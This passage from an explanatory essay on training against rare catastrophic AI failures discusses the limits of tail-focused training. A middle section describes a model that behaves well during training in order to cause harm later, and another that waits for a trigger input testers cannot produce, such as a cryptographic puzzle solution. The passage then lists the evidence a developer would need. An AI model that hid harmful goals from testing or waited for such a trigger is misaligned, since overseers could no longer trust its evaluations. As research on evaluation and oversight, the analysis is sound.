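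They argue that training on such estimates could teach a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in training. They haven't shown this for a useful model. The accuracy guarantees cover only untrained networks, and the method needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs. In a small training experiment, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

### Models that behave well only in training

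All of these methods become much less reliable if a model can tell when it is being trained or tested. The Alignment Research Center describes a model with harmful goals that behaves well during training so that it can cause harm later. Its training losses would all be low, so the tail would contain only ordinary errors. Changing α wouldn't help, because no training example would show the harmful behavior.

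The center hopes that better estimates could expose such a model. Even a very capable model might occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, which would give it a small but measurable probability of acting harmfully. But the essay also describes a model that waits for a particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. Testers who can't produce that input may be unable to detect the plan.

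A simpler version of the problem doesn't require the model to recognize anything. Suppose it acts harmfully at random, with a probability of one in a billion each time it is used. In 10 million training episodes, the chance of seeing even one harmful act is about 1%. In 10 billion uses after training, we would expect about ten.

The essay argues that these cases could happen, but it doesn't measure how real models behave. The cases are still relevant to tail training because a good result on the training tail wouldn't distinguish a safe model from one that only behaves well during training.

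### What a developer would have to show

To show that tail training has made catastrophic failures acceptably rare, a developer would need several kinds of evidence:

- How often the failure, or a realistic simulation of it, occurred in training, and what share of the tail's weight it received.
- How often the detector misses failures, measured on planted examples that include deliberate attempts to fool it. If it catches only half of them, three million clean trials support a rate below two in a million, not one in a million.
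- A comparison with average-loss training on the same data, including the same simulated and adversarial cases. If both do equally well, the extra data deserve the credit.
- Results on kinds of failure that the developer left out of training, with several wordings or variations of each, and with testers who didn't help to train the model.
- An upper confidence limit on the failure rate that takes into account the number and variety of uses in deployment. If the limit relies on importance sampling or a forecast, the developer should also check that method against direct sampling on more common failures.
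- Evidence that tests predict deployment, such as similar rates of minor failures in tests and in monitored use. This would make the other results more credible, but it couldn't rule out a model that is waiting for a particular opportunity.
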